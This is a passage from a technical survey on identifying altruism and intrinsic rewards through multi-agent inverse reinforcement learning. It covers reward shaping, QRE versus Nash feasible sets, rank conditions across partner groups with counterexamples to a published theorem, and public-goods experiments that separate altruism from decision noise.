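The kitchen is a counterexample. Suppose Ana is kind and we shape only Ben's reward, with $\phi_2 = 1$ when he has a tomato. He has a tomato in the next state with probability 0.73, so he gains $0.9 \times 0.73 = 0.66$ in every step and loses 1 in steps that he starts with a tomato. His reward becomes 0.66 whether or not he has a tomato. Ben has no choices, so his behaviour stays the same, but Ana now has no reason to help him and would pass only 31 per cent of the time.

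To restore her behaviour, Ana's own reward must rise by 1 whenever Ben has a tomato. In general, write $D_i(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_i(s')\mid s] - \phi_i(s)$ for the average shaping of agent $i$'s reward. The changes to the first agent's intrinsic reward that preserve both policies are then

$$\delta r_1(s,a_1) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_1(s')\mid s,a_1] - \phi_1(s) + \frac{\lambda_1\big(\lambda_2 D_1(s) - D_2(s)\big)}{1-\lambda_1\lambda_2},$$

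and the second agent's follow by swapping the indices. The last term is the correction to Proposition 1. Because of it, an observer who knows for certain that Ana has $\lambda = 1$ still can't tell whether Ben is the one who wants the tomatoes or she is.

The correction still leaves one free number per state for each agent, as in Proposition 1. The simulated kitchen in Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments has 3,420 states and five actions. Each cook's policy provides four independent numbers per state, or 13,680 in all, to determine 17,100 intrinsic rewards. That leaves 3,420 numbers undetermined for each cook, not counting the altruism level.

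Shaping also explains why altruism is hard to detect. Ana's concern for Ben depends on how much better off he is in one state than in another. But a suitable $\phi_2$ can change his average reward in each state by any amount, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the equations for $D_2$ always have a solution. For example, if Ben always walks over to the tomatoes, he may like either having them or the walk itself. Shaping even removes the exception for altruism levels whose product is 1, since it can bring the two agents' average rewards into the required proportion, so one pair's behaviour is compatible with every combination of altruism levels.

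### Feasible rewards under Nash equilibrium and QRE

Since the data are consistent with many rewards, some researchers study the whole *feasible set*. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it for a single agent as all the objectives the agent may be optimising. The set always contains the true reward, but it gives no basis for choosing among its members.

Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible set for a Markov game as the rewards under which the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium. As the stag hunt showed, some of these rewards turn the game into a different one. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, each hunter gets 2 if both hunt the stag, −1 if both take hares, and 0 otherwise. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, which matches the observed behaviour, but neither hunter would ever go for a hare.

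Such errors can be harmful when somebody uses the inferred reward. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which agents trained on a feasible reward settle into behaviour that isn't an equilibrium of the true game. An agent could then gain an amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating, which is the same order as the largest possible return.

An observer can learn little about altruism from a Nash equilibrium, even when the intrinsic payoffs are known. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, if both hunters choose stag, the observer learns only that $4+4\lambda \ge 3$, so $\lambda$ is at least −0.25. If both choose hare, the observer learns nothing about $\lambda$, because a hunter who switched to stag would lose 3 whatever $\lambda$ was. Under QRE, the frequency of stag gives an equation instead of an inequality, which determines a single value of $\lambda$.

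QRE also narrows the possibilities for unknown payoffs, because it gives every action some probability. Let $x$ again be the advantage of stag when the partner chooses stag, and $y$ its advantage when the partner chooses hare. An observed Nash equilibrium at stag requires only that $x \ge 0$ and leaves $y$ free. With $\beta = 1$, a QRE with 90 per cent stag requires that $0.9x + 0.1y = 2.20$. The inferred game could have an equilibrium in which one hunter chooses stag and the other hare only if $x \le 0$ for the hunter choosing hare, which would require $y \ge 22$. The observer could reject such a large advantage as implausible.

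Freihaut and Ramponi found the same pattern in simple simulated games. Rewards inferred from a QRE created no new pure equilibria (those in which no agent chooses at random), and they correlated more strongly with the true rewards than those inferred from a Nash equilibrium. They attribute this partly to the QRE being unique, though some games have several QREs at high $\beta$. But the narrowing in the stag hunt occurs because the partner sometimes chooses hare, and it does not depend on uniqueness. It also does not preserve every feature of the game, since the values $x = y = 2.20$ also fit and make stag the better choice whatever the partner does.

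### Why only averages are visible

For general rewards, the log-policy equation gives an explicit formula only for an agent's reward averaged over the partner's policy, the same limit that Liu and Lin found for firms. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an observer can choose the first agent's rewards freely for all but one of the partner's actions, then set the reward for the remaining action to give the right average. If each agent has five actions, the first agent has 25 rewards per state but only five averages, which are known only up to shaping. In Liu and Lin's smallest example, with two states and two actions for each player, one player has eight payoffs, and its behaviour against one rival policy gives two equations.

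Setting the last reward requires dividing by the probability of the partner's remaining action, so rare actions magnify errors. Freihaut and Ramponi bound the number of samples sufficient to estimate the feasible set to a given accuracy. The bound grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest probability of any action, so lowering $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it ten-thousandfold. Agents that choose their best actions more consistently are closer to a Nash equilibrium, but they give an observer less information about what would happen if they acted differently.

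The latest version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper adds results for *linearly separable* rewards, which split into one part for each agent's action:

$$R_1(s,a_1,a_2) = R_{1A}(s,a_1) + R_{1B}(s,a_2).$$

The altruism model has this form, with $R_{1A} = r_1$ and $R_{1B} = \lambda_1 r_2$. If each agent has five actions, separability reduces the number of unknowns per state from 25 to ten.

Freihaut and Ramponi state that separable rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees two games in which the partner follows the same policy but the transitions differ sufficiently. However, only the sum $R_{1A}(s,a_1) + \bar{R}_{1B}(s)$ appears in the equations, where $\bar{R}_{1B}$ is the average of $R_{1B}$ over the partner's actions. Different transitions can remove the ambiguity from shaping and fix this sum up to a constant, but they can't determine how it divides between $R_{1A}$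 and $\bar{R}_{1B}$.

To tell whether Ana is altruistic, we need to know that division. The kind and the selfish Ana have the same average effective reward in every state. Rearranging the kitchen so that passed tomatoes sometimes roll off the counter would change how often both Anas pass them by the same amount, as long as Ben's policy stayed the same. Freihaut and Ramponi also give a condition for partners whose policies differ between the two games. But as stated, when both players have the same number of actions, it requires more independent equations than one player's behaviour in two games can provide.

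### What prior beliefs and bounds can repair

A Bayesian observer always gets a posterior distribution over altruism levels, even if the data contain no information about them. Villin and Dimitrakakis use a Gaussian prior centred on zero for each intrinsic reward and a uniform prior for the altruism level. They argue that it is safer to assume no reward where the data provide little information than to imagine incentives in states the agents never reach.

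In the small kitchen, priors of this kind can't separate kindness from hostility. For every explanation in which Ana has altruism level $\lambda$ and Ben has rewards $r_B$, there is another with $-\lambda$ and $-r_B$. For example, Ana could be kind and Ben like tomatoes, or she could be hostile and he dislike them. Without bounds on the rewards, both explanations have the same prior probability and predict the same behaviour, so the posterior probability that Ana is hostile stays at 50 per cent after any number of passes.

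The observer can break this tie by learning from another source that Ben likes tomatoes. If Ben had choices, his behaviour could also help, but only in combination with the observer's prior. For example, if that prior favours simple rewards over elaborate ones and Ben keeps fetching tomatoes, the observer can infer that he probably likes them.

Bounds on rewards help in some games but not in others. Suppose that all intrinsic rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments, and that the altruism level $\lambda$ lies between −5 and 5. If the observer doesn't know what tomatoes are worth to Ben, every altruism level still fits, because he may be indifferent to them and Ana may enjoy passing. If the observer knows that a tomato is worth 1 to Ben, only levels between −0.56 and 1.67 fit, ranging from a hostile Ana who loves passing to a very kind Ana who hates it.

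Bounds on rewards are most useful when some rewards reach them. If one of Ana's actions in a state is worth 0 to her and another is worth 1, adding the same amount to both, or subtracting it from both, would push one of them outside the permitted range. This rules out the adjustment $x_1(s)$ that would hide a change in her altruism. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's randomly generated games, every intrinsic reward is either 0 or 1, so both values probably occur in many states.

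This may be why one of their methods did well with a single group, despite the lack of identifiability. In three-player games, the method that compares demonstrations with a computed QRE had an altruism error of 0.059, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Their other method had an error of 0.352 with the same amount of single-group data, so the bounds didn't guarantee success. An observer of people in a real kitchen would also have to justify the bounds, which assume a limit on how much each person can have at stake.

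A single group's behaviour can reveal more if we make assumptions about the form of the reward. In the zero-sum games that Liao and colleagues study, the behaviour of two players with five actions each gives eight equations. These are too few to determine 25 separate payoffs, but enough for up to eight feature weights if their rank condition holds. In the kitchen, an observer could calculate that $\lambda = 1$ if they knew what a tomato is worth to Ben, that passing reduces Ana's own reward by 0.4, and that she gets no reward of her own from Ben's tomatoes. But if Ana were selfish and enjoyed passing, the same assumptions, now false, would still give $\lambda = 1$ and fit her behaviour just as well.

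## Does watching agents with different partners separate altruism from self-interest?

When Ana gets a new partner, the partner's different behaviour changes the dynamics she faces, and a different person's welfare is at stake. An explanation of her behaviour that fits one pairing may therefore fail in another.

In the kitchen where Ben had no choices to make, four versions of Ana all passed him 73 per cent of the tomatoes. Suppose Ana also works with Chloe, who catches every tomato but gets nothing from having one, and with Dan, who values tomatoes as much as Ben does but lets half of them roll off the counter. The same formulas as before give these rates of passing:

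| Ana's motive | With Ben | With Chloe | With Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind ($\lambda = 1$) | 73% | 31% | 52% |
| Selfish ($\lambda = 0$) | 73% | 73% | 52% |
| Hostile ($\lambda = -1$) | 73% | 94% | 52% |
| Warm glow ($\lambda = 0$) | 73% | 73% | 73% |

When Ana's partner is Chloe, the kind Ana no longer has a reason to pass the tomato, and the hostile Ana no longer has anything to resent. The selfish Ana and the Ana who gets a warm glow from passing behave the same way with Chloe. They behave differently with Dan, because only the selfish Ana cares whether the tomato arrives.

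These comparisons work only if the observer knows what each partner wants. Otherwise, a fall from 73 to 31 per cent with Chloe could also mean that Ana is hostile, Ben is indifferent to tomatoes and Chloe wants them. The observer therefore needs evidence about Ben and Chloe as well, and it helps if they change partners too.

### What varied dynamics reveal about one agent

The idea of varying the dynamics comes from work on single agents. In one environment, potential shaping leaves one free number per state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that these numbers are the agent's values for the states, which its policy does not constrain at all. If the same agent also acts in a second environment, its two policies give two expressions for the same reward, each with its own unknown values. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, equating the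 two expressions gives $|S||A|$ equations for $2|S|$ unknown values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

Changing the discount factor can have the same effect as changing the dynamics. If Ana's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the selfish Ana would pass Ben 55 per cent of the tomatoes, while the Ana with a warm glow would still pass 73 per cent.

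*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) expresses the requirement as a rank condition that a computer can check, and proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient. The condition held in all 100 randomly generated pairs of 18-state environments. In a 100-state grid, changing only the discount factor was enough to satisfy it.

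Rolland and colleagues also found a common situation in which no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. This happens when the state includes an *exogenous variable*, which the agent's actions don't affect. The weather is an example, and an agent that can't change the weather can't show through its actions how much it likes sunshine. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, where productivity was exogenous, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. The reward became identifiable once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment.

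Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a useful answer from limited data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an agent that is rewarded for being in one of two states. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on the next state, and in the second, one action in one state has a very slight effect. The rank condition holds, but the opposite of the true reward fits the observed behavior almost as well, since the agent has little reason to prefer any action. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state, an agent trained on the reversed reward would leave it.

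Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments as an angle $\theta$ between their sets of shaping ambiguities. Their bound on the error in a new environment is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In a simulated grid where one agent walked in a north wind and another in an east wind, the inferred reward worked better in new environments when the winds were stronger. Two partners who behave almost alike give an agent two similar environments, as very light winds do.

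### From environments to groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis get their varied dynamics from the agents themselves. The rules of the kitchen stay fixed, but Ana's induced dynamics change with her partner's policy. For an agent $i$ in groups $g$ and $g'$, let $T^{g}_{a}$ be the matrix of state transitions that the agent faces in group $g$ when it takes action $a$. The rank condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

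(The condition as printed lacks the $\gamma$ in the last block, although the proof includes it. Without that $\gamma$, a constant shift would no longer cancel and the rank would usually be $2|S|$.)

The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each state's value in each group. A shaping of the agent's reward can be undetectable only if some function $\phi$ produces it under the first group's dynamics and some function $\phi'$ produces it under the second's. Under the rank condition, this is possible only if both functions are constant. If the partners in both groups behaved identically, the two halves of the matrix would be equal and the rank would be only $|S|$.

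Villin and Dimitrakakis draw three conclusions from this condition:

- **Corollary 1.** If the altruism levels are known and the condition holds for one agent, its intrinsic reward is identifiable up to a shift that depends only on the state. For a selfish agent, the shift is a constant.
- **Corollary 2.** If the altruism levels are known and the condition holds for every agent, all intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to a constant.
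- **Theorem 1.** If the altruism levels are unknown, they are exactly identifiable, and the intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to a constant, if and only if the condition holds for every agent.

Three groups are enough for the theorem. For games with $n$ players, Villin and Dimitrakakis add one extra agent and form the groups $\{1,\dots,n\}$, $\{2,\dots,n+1\}$ and $\{1,3,\dots,n+1\}$. If three cooks work each shift, for example, four cooks can work as $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{2,3,4\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$. With two cooks per shift, the groups are the three possible pairs of three cooks.

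### The proof and its gaps

The proof supposes that an observer changes the estimate of Ana's altruism level by $\delta$. In every group, this adds $\delta$ times her partners' average reward to her effective reward. The observer could try to hide the change in three places:

1. **Ana's value function.** The rank condition allows it to shift only by a constant, but the added term varies with the state.
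2. **Ana's own reward.** The observer could subtract the added term from it, but the same subtraction would have to work in both groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that it can't, because the partners behave differently and so have different average rewards.
3. **The partners' rewards.** The observer could rescale them by $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$, but this would change the partners' own predicted behaviour.

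The argument about Ana's own reward usually holds, but agents who behave differently can still have the same average reward. If Ben gets a reward of 1 for chopping and Chloe gets 1 for stirring, and each does that job 80 per cent of the time, both average 0.8.

A small game shows that the theorem can fail for this reason. Two cooks share a pot that is too heavy for one. At each step, each cook either lifts or doesn't, and the pot is on the stove at the next step only if both lifted. Ana gets 1 whenever the pot is on the stove. Ben and Chloe get nothing from anything, but Ben has $\lambda = 1$ and helps Ana, while Chloe has $\lambda = -1$ and hinders her. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 4$, there are equilibria in which they lift at these rates:

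| Pair | First cook lifts | Second cook lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 97% | 97% |
| Ana and Chloe | 59% | 11% |
| Ben and Chloe | 50% | 50% |

In this game, the rank condition holds for a cook whenever that cook's two partners lift at different rates. Let $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ be the differences in $\phi$ and $\phi'$ between the two states, and let $q$ and $q'$ be the partners' rates of lifting. The next state doesn't depend on the present one, so $\Delta = \Delta'$. The effect of lifting must also match, so $q\Delta = q'\Delta'$. If $q \neq q'$, both differences are zero and the rank is 3, as required. The condition holds for all three cooks.

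Ana's altruism level nevertheless has no effect on her behaviour. It multiplies her partners' rewards, which are always zero, so she would lift just as often with $\lambda = 5$ as with $\lambda = -5$. It would matter only if she worked with a partner whose rewards were not always zero.

The "only if" part of the theorem fails too. Suppose a set of groups identifies everyone's altruism, and somebody then puts a radio in the kitchen that switches stations at random. The radio is an exogenous variable, so the rank condition fails and the observer can't learn which station Ana prefers. But nobody's behaviour changes, and averaging over the stations turns any explanation of that behaviour into an explanation for the kitchen without the radio. The altruism levels are therefore still identifiable.

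### Hiding altruism in two places at once

The proof has another gap, because it examines the three hiding places one at a time. Suppose Ben and Chloe are now selfish and do want the pot on the stove, which is worth 1 to Ben and 2 to Chloe. Each also has their own cost or pleasure in lifting, such that Ben lifts 80 per cent of the time with Ana and Chloe 40 per cent. Ana gets 1 when the pot is on the stove and $c$ for the act of lifting. Her advantage from lifting is

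$$\text{with Ben: } c + 0.9\times0.8\,(1+\lambda) = c + 0.72 + 0.72\lambda,$$

$$\text{with Chloe: } c + 0.9\times0.4\,(1+2\lambda) = c + 0.36 + 0.72\lambda.$$

A selfish Ana with $c = 0$ behaves exactly like a kind Ana with $\lambda = 1$ and $c = -0.72$. Her partners are selfish, so only her behaviour matters to them, not her motives. The partners' rewards vary between states and between groups, and with $\beta = 1$ the rank condition holds for all three cooks. Their behaviour still doesn't reveal the change in altruism, because Ana's own reward and her value function change together.

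The argument needs a stronger condition, under which the effects of the agent's *own choices* differ enough between the groups:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} T^{g}_{a_2}-T^{g}_{a_1} & T^{g'}_{a_2}-T^{g'}_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ T^{g}_{a_{|A|}}-T^{g}_{a_1} & T^{g'}_{a_{|A|}}-T^{g'}_{a_1}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-2.$$

In the pot game, this rank is 1 instead of 2. In games with more than two states, the condition requires at least three actions, because with only two the matrix has too few rows. Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated games have five actions, so they meet this requirement.

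Under the stronger condition, a rival explanation can change each agent's intrinsic reward only by some function of the state, $x_i(s)$. If the agents play in pairs, the rival altruism level $\tilde\lambda_i$ must satisfy

$$x_i(s) + \tilde\lambda_i\,x_j(s) + (\tilde\lambda_i-\lambda_i)\,\bar r_j(s) = \text{constant}$$

for every partner $j$ of agent $i$, where $\bar r_j(s)$ is that partner's average reward when playing with $i$. If the observer already knows what the partners want, then $x_j$ is zero. Subtracting the equation for partner $k$ from the one for partner $j$ leaves

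$$(\tilde\lambda_i-\lambda_i)\,\big(\bar r_j(s)-\bar r_k(s)\big) = \text{constant}.$$

The altruism level is therefore identifiable if the difference between the two partners' average rewards varies from state to state. The theorem includes neither this condition nor the stronger rank condition. When Ben and Chloe want nothing, the difference is always zero. When they want the pot on the stove, the difference varies, but Ana's altruism still cannot be identified because the stronger rank condition fails.

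If we don't know what the partners want either, altruism can still look like self-interest in some cases. Suppose all three cooks care only about having soup on the table. They might all be selfish, with soup worth 2 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 0.5 to Chloe, or soup might be worth 1 to each of them, with altruism levels of 1, 0 and −0.5. Their effective rewards are the same in both cases, whoever works with whom. So people who share a goal but seem to care about it to different degrees may instead differ in how much they care about each other. If Ana also wanted something that didn't matter to the others, the two explanations would no longer give the same effective rewards, and under the stronger condition we could identify all three altruism levels from the three pairings.

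Corollary 2 also has an exception when everyone has $\lambda = -1$. Adding the same function of the state to everyone's intrinsic reward then changes nobody's effective reward, because the others' average gain cancels each agent's own. An observer who knows the cooks are rivals can learn who likes a hot kitchen more than the others do, but not whether any of them likes it.

### Friends and strangers

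The theorem also assumes that the agents are in an exact quantal response equilibrium, that they all share a known $\beta$, and that the transitions are known. The equilibrium doesn't have to be unique, since the equations use only the observed policies.

In practice, the observer has to estimate the partners' policies, and with them the induced dynamics. Rolland and colleagues show how large an error their rank test can tolerate. With five actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix must be more than about 2.8 times the error in the transition matrices. (A singular value of zero means that some combination of the columns cancels exactly.)

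The assumption that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards is also less likely to hold in new groups. Ana may pass fewer tomatoes to a newcomer because she doesn't know yet that he wants them.

When partners change, the assumption most likely to fail is that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. Suppose Ben and Chloe both get 1 from having a tomato. Ana dislikes passing but is fond of Ben, with an altruism level of 1 towards him and 0 towards Chloe. She passes Ben 73 per cent of the tomatoes and Chloe 31 per cent. An observer who assumes a single altruism level could fit these rates perfectly by concluding that Ana is kind to everyone and Chloe doesn't want tomatoes. If Chloe's behaviour elsewhere shows that she wants them as much as Ben does, a single level no longer fits, because it predicts the same rate for both partners. The observer could then at least tell that something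 is wrong.

The observer could instead give Ana a separate weight for each of her two partners. If the observer knows what the partners want and the stronger rank condition holds, the observer can identify both weights unless the partners' average rewards rise and fall together in a fixed proportion. Two partners who want different things, such as tomatoes and onions, can therefore reveal both weights.

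If both partners want tomatoes equally, the observer can identify only the difference between Ana's weights on them. Weights of 1 for Ben and 0 for Chloe predict the same behaviour as weights of 0 and −1 if, in the second case, Ana also gets a reward of 1 herself whenever her partner has a tomato. The observer can tell that she favours Ben over Chloe, but not whether she likes Ben or dislikes Chloe.

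### Where varied groups come from

Villin and Dimitrakakis say that demonstrations from several groups often arise naturally and take little extra effort to collect. Shift rotas and sports teams, for example, put the same people in different groups. In their simulated games, using several groups generally improved the estimates, unless each group had too few demonstrations. But they concede that the rank condition is hard to verify in practice and that observers can't freely choose agents to satisfy it.

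Natural variation may also be slight, as in Liu and Lin's airline data, or misleading, because people often choose whom they work with. If Ana signs up for shifts with her friends, her record shows how she treats people she likes, and a model that assigns her one altruism level for all partners will overestimate her general goodwill. Assigning partners at random would avoid this selection, but Ana would still favour her friends when paired with them.

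An observer who can decide which agents are grouped together can choose groups that will be informative. Research on single agents has studied the similar problem of choosing environments. The method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts the environment as it learns, so that each new demonstration is informative. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but lacked theoretical guarantees.

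Their own method provides such guarantees for a fixed list of environments. It first goes through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment in which the agent's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

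The guarantees don't apply directly to groups, because Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is the same in every environment and linear in the unknown parameters. With altruism, the effective reward changes with the group and contains the product of two unknowns, $\lambda_i$ and $r_k$. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave the active choice of groups to future work.

The observer can also become one of the partners. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the observer commits to a policy, watches how its partner responds, and rules out the rewards that are inconsistent with the response. It then picks one of the remaining rewards at random, plays an optimal policy for that reward, and watches again. Committing to a policy also helps if the partner makes noisy choices, because the partner has only one soft response to a fixed policy, so the observer doesn't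 have to work out which equilibrium the pair is in.

A programmed cook could imitate Dan's clumsiness whenever the observer needed different dynamics. Varying whose welfare is at stake is harder, because Ana must believe that her partner benefits in some situations and not in others. An experimenter could pay a human partner for only some outcomes and tell Ana which ones.

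## Can altruism be told apart from random error?

An experimenter who sets the payments knows what each person stands to gain or lose, but not how erratically that person chooses. The arguments about changing partners used a known inverse temperature $\beta$. When $\beta$ is unknown, a generous act may be a mistake, so the observer has to infer altruism and error together.

Suppose Ana can pay 1 to give Ben $b$. Keeping her money is worth 0 to her and giving is worth $b\lambda - 1$, so under the logit model she gives with probability

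$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(b\lambda-1))}.$$

Three versions of Ana give at these rates:

| Ana's parameters | $b = 3$ | $b = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ | 62% | 82% |
| $\lambda = 0.4$, $\beta = 2.5$ | 62% | 92% |
| $\lambda = 0$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 38% | 38% |

At $b = 3$ the first two are indistinguishable, because the second cares less about Ben but follows her preferences more closely. The third doesn't care about Ben at all and still gives more than a third of the time, so a moderate rate of giving is weak evidence of altruism. Her indifference shows in her rate of giving, which stays the same when the gift becomes more valuable to him.

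### Changing the cost and the benefit separately

Let giving cost Ana $c$, and let her also get a warm glow $g$ from the act itself. The log-odds of giving are then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(\lambda b - c + g).$$

One more unit of benefit to Ben raises the log-odds by $\beta\lambda$, and one more unit of cost to Ana lowers them by $\beta$, so the ratio of the two effects is $\lambda$. Once the observer knows $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the overall level of giving determines $g$.

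If there is no warm glow and the cost is 1, two values of $b$ are enough to find both $\beta$ and $\lambda$. The first Ana's log-odds are 0.5 at $b = 3$ and 1.5 at $b = 5$, so $\beta\lambda = 0.5$. Substituting this into the formula gives $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. With 100 choices at each value of $b$, the standard error is about 0.17 for $\lambda$ and 0.65 for $\beta$.

Raising the cost and the benefit by the same factor doesn't help tell altruism from random error. If they double from 1 and 3 to 2 and 6, the first two Anas both give 73 per cent of the time.

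Economists have mostly studied the problem with public goods games. Each of $n$ people has tokens to keep or contribute. A token is worth 1 to someone who keeps it, but a contributed token pays $m$ to every member of the group, including the contributor. With $m$ below 1, a selfish person should contribute nothing. Economists usually weight the sum of the others' payoffs instead of their average. If $\alpha$ is the weight on each other person, then $\lambda = (n-1)\alpha$, and the advantage of contributing a token is

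$$m - 1 + \alpha m(n-1) + g.$$

Many experiments vary $m$, and raising it makes contributing both cheaper and more useful to others. In a group of four, someone with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ and no warm glow has log-odds of $1.3m - 1$ of contributing a single token. A person with no altruism, a warm glow of 0.23 and $\beta = 1.3$ has the same log-odds at every value of $m$.

### Mistakes in both directions

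Another problem with the usual design is that a selfish person can only err by giving too much. *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1996) changed this by varying the value of a kept token. In each round, 48 students in Barcelona played in groups of four with nine tokens each. A contributed token paid everyone in the group $V$ points, where $V$ was 6 or 10. A kept token paid its owner $r$ points, drawn each round from 1 to 20. When $r$ was below $V$, even a selfish person should have contributed, so keeping the token was a visible mistake.

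Palfrey and Prisbrey looked for the threshold of $r/V$ below which people contributed. It should be 1 for selfish people and higher for altruists. When they fitted a single threshold to everyone, the value that misclassified the fewest decisions was exactly 1. They also estimated a separate threshold for each person in each treatment. These centred on 1, with roughly as many below it (spiteful) as above it (altruistic). If they left out the rounds in which a selfish person should contribute, their data showed about as much apparent generosity as earlier experiments had.

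Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, reported a warm glow that varied between people and was small on average, and rejected an altruism effect. The working paper behind it, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, describes sessions of 16 people at Caltech with $V$ set at 3, 6, 10 or 15. When contributing a token was in a participant's own interest, the participant kept it only 4 per cent of the time. The best single threshold for all participants was 1.1, which misclassified 12.5 per cent of decisions.

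This design measures noise well, but it separates altruism from warm glow less clearly. People contribute up to $r = V + g$ if they feel a warm glow, and up to $r = V(1+3\alpha)$ if they are altruistic and in a group of four. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, compared Palfrey and Prisbrey's average warm glow of 2.2 points with their own altruism estimate, which implies a threshold of about $1.2V$. They found that the two rules clearly disagree on only three of the experiment's combinations of $r$ and $V$, and concluded that the conflict between the two sets of results was largely illusory.

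### Early likelihoods with altruism and noise

Anderson and colleagues' own estimate came from one of the early likelihoods to combine a logit equilibrium with altruism. They write the noise as $\mu = 1/\beta$. For someone who can contribute any amount $x$ up to an endowment, the probability density is proportional to $\exp(-\kappa x)$, with

$$\kappa = \frac{1 - m - g - \alpha m(n-1)}{\mu}.$$

Average contributions then lie between half the endowment and what a person who made no errors would give. Noise alone makes contributions rise with $m$. Altruism makes them rise with group size too, because more people benefit from each token, but neither noise nor a warm glow has this effect.

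Fitting the model to the last five of ten rounds in experiments by Isaac, Walker and others gave estimates of $\alpha = 0.067$ and $\mu = 0.026$ dollars, each with a standard error of 0.001. With $m = 0.3$, participants contributed 6 per cent of their endowments in groups of four, 23 per cent in groups of ten and 58 per cent in groups of 40. At a cent per token, the fitted model predicts 7, 19 and 63 per cent.

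Part of this increase is unrelated to altruism. Each person had 62 tokens in the groups of four and 25 in the groups of ten, so people in the groups of ten had less to lose by choosing carelessly. With the same noise and no altruism, the model predicts a rise from 6 to 15 per cent. It predicts only 7 per cent for groups of 40, where each person had 50 tokens, so the evidence for altruism comes mainly from these large groups. The sessions with $m = 0.75$ showed no group-size effect, and Anderson and colleagues found no sign of altruism when they used those sessions alone. When they added a warm-glow term, its estimate was negative and statistically insignificant, and it had a correlation of −0.98 with the altruism estimate.

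### Ten one-shot decisions

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated the cost of contributing from the benefit to others. They gave 32 students 25 tokens in each of ten situations. A kept token was worth 5 cents. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to its owner, for a net cost of 3 or 1 cents, and paid each other group member between 2 and 12 cents. Participants learned nothing about the others' decisions until the end, when a die determined which one of the ten situations would count. This left them little opportunity to reward each other or build a reputation.

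The table gives the average contributions, with the predictions that follow from Goeree and colleagues' linear model:

| Cost per token | Benefit to others per token | Tokens contributed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 3 people × 2 cents | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 cents | 1 person × 6 cents | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 cents | 3 people × 6 cents | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| 1 cent | 1 person × 2 cents | 6.7 | 10.2 |
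| 1 cent | 1 person × 4 cents | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| 1 cent | 1 person × 6 cents | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 cent | 3 people × 2 cents | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 cent | 1 person × 12 cents | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| 1 cent | 3 people × 4 cents | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 1 cent | 3 people × 6 cents | 14.3 | 14.8 |

The model has two parameters, altruism, estimated at $\alpha = 0.10$ (standard error 0.01), and noise, estimated at $\mu = 19$ cents (standard error 3). A person with this altruism and no noise would pay at most 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Other people's contributions add the same amount to the value of every option a person has, so they cancel out of the formula for that person's choice probabilities. The likelihood is therefore the same as in the single-agent Boltzmann model, even though this is an equilibrium model.

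The linear model had a log-likelihood of −1,011.3. Random choice would give −1,042.6, and noise with no altruism would give about −1,021, based on the averages in the table. Replacing altruism with a warm glow gave −1,020.2, hardly better than noise alone. When the model included both terms, altruism stayed significant and the warm glow did not. These results are better evidence of concern for others' payoffs than the earlier experiments, because people gave more when their gifts did more good and the cost stayed the same.

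However, the standard errors are probably too small, because they are calculated as if all 320 decisions were independent, when each person made ten of them. When Goeree and colleagues gave each person a separate altruism weight, the log-likelihood rose to −847.1, although they left out three people who never contributed. The 29 individual weights ranged from about −0.5 to 0.5. Of these, 23 were positive, and only one of the negative weights differed significantly from zero.

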